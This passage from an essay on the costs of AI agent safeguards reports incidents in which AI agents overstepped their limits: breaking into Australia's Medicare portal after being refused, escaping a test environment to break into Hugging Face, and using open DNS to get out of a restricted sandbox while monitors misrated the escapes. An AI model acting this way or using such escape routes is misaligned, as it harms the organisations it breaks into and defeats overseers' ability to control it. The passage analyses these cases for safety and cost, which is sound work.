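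A less restrictive safeguard would be to monitor for agents that keep trying after a refusal. In The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argues that this pattern should have been a red flag. But websites also refuse requests for routine reasons, such as an expired link or a page that requires a login. Somebody would have to tune the monitor to distinguish an agent that tries a second public source from one that attacks the first.

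Greater capability probably made the breach more likely, since a weaker model might not have found the flaw. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI told Axios that insufficient security controls and faster model progress than it expected had led to a series of incidents it had disclosed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing and that Google's Gemini broke into several systems by guessing login details. In the cost model, such cases point to a negative b for some safeguards. A model with better judgement about its authority would have stopped at the refusal, but a model can be skilled at finding flaws without having that judgement.

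The political response will create lasting work, unlike fixing the portal, which is a one-off job. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent checks of their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If it passes, companies whose agents have never broken into a system will also have to do the work of complying.

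### A search that costs half a million dollars a day

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. OpenAI then began searching its old training and evaluation logs for similar behaviour, which is how it found the Medicare breach.

The logs total about 50 petabytes, about 14,000 times what the imaginary company with 1,000 long tasks a day would store in 180 days. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. OpenAI uses nearly 7,000 high-end processors to review the logs. AI systems narrow the results in three rounds before people investigate individual cases.

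The search costs more than $500,000 a day (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*). That is about $3 an hour for each processor, so the figure may cover little besides computing. Thirty days at this rate would cost at least $15 million. This cost should not be attributed entirely to the Medicare breach, because the search covers many incidents and began before OpenAI knew about that one.

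By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A notice doesn't mean an agent reached private data, but the recipient still has to find out whether the activity did any harm. OpenAI is offering credits from a $1 billion fund to help.

Both sides of the argument about capability can cite this example. OpenAI couldn't have searched the logs without capable models to read them, but capable agents produced the logs and the behaviour that made the search necessary. An alarm in June might have spared OpenAI part of the search, though the company would then have paid to monitor every run, including the vast majority in which nothing went wrong.

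### A gap in OpenAI's sandbox

The Medicare agent could reach the public internet, but an OpenAI agent in a later incident was supposed to be cut off from it. On 20 September 2026, that agent was in a restricted training environment, trying to identify the author of a blog post. The sandbox had left open DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and the agent used it to reach a public chatbot. Claude Code's rule for `ping` had a similar weakness.

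According to OpenAI's account in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after about 15 minutes and a person began examining the case three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. Faster detection alone would have helped little. OpenAI decided to review its procedures for intervening.

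The company also found earlier cases of agents reaching outside services in this way. Its monitoring system had rated some of them as less serious than they were. In certain cases, an agent's requests had left the sandbox, but the system classified the attempt to get out as failed because the agent did not get the information it was looking for.

Afterwards, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent a repeat. It limited address lookups to a short list of domains and began adding detectors for unusual lookups. These rules are easy to add once somebody knows they are needed, and they would probably have prevented the incident. But other gaps may remain, so OpenAI also sped up its testing of research environments and network controls.

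The interruption to OpenAI's research may have cost much more than the new rules. The company suspended training of its most advanced models. It decided not to resume training the model involved and plans to start a new run with additional tests. The reports don't estimate the cost of the lost work.

As in the Medicare incident, using a more capable model offered no protection, because the agent could find a way out and kept going despite the restriction. Neither incident involved a product that customers were using. An office assistant with stronger safeguards might behave better, but a company with a smaller security team than OpenAI's may well leave more gaps in its sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring as standing parts of its work from training to deployment, so at least some of this expense is permanent.

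### The agents that did no harm

Incident reports include known failures but rarely how often agents used the same access safely. The Replit case doesn't show how many live databases its agent had changed without trouble. No attacks through EchoLeak are known, but that doesn't show how many companies had the vulnerable settings or how many attackers tried.

OpenAI's search covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, which gives an unusually large denominator for an incident rate. If it had covered two billion, and each of 100 notices reflected ten troublesome runs, one run in two million would have caused a reportable problem. That would make such behaviour very rare, but the estimate could be far off in either direction. Many of the runs may have had no internet access, which would make the rate higher for those that did. The search was also unfinished, and it can count only the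 incidents it detects.

Serious failures with obvious victims are more likely to become public than less visible ones. Lemkin noticed at once that his database was gone, but Services Australia learned of the break-in only when OpenAI told it. Companies that keep poor logs may never discover their own incidents, and will then look safer than companies that search thoroughly.

The time spent on prevention is equally hard to see, because it is spread over everyone who never had an incident. Suppose a coding service has 100,000 customers and keeping separate databases takes each of them ten minutes a month, or 200,000 hours a year in total. If a deletion takes 40 hours to repair, the separation saves time overall only if it prevents more than 5,000 deletions a year. If the victims have no backups and each needs 2,000 hours to rebuild the data, the threshold falls to 100 deletions a year.
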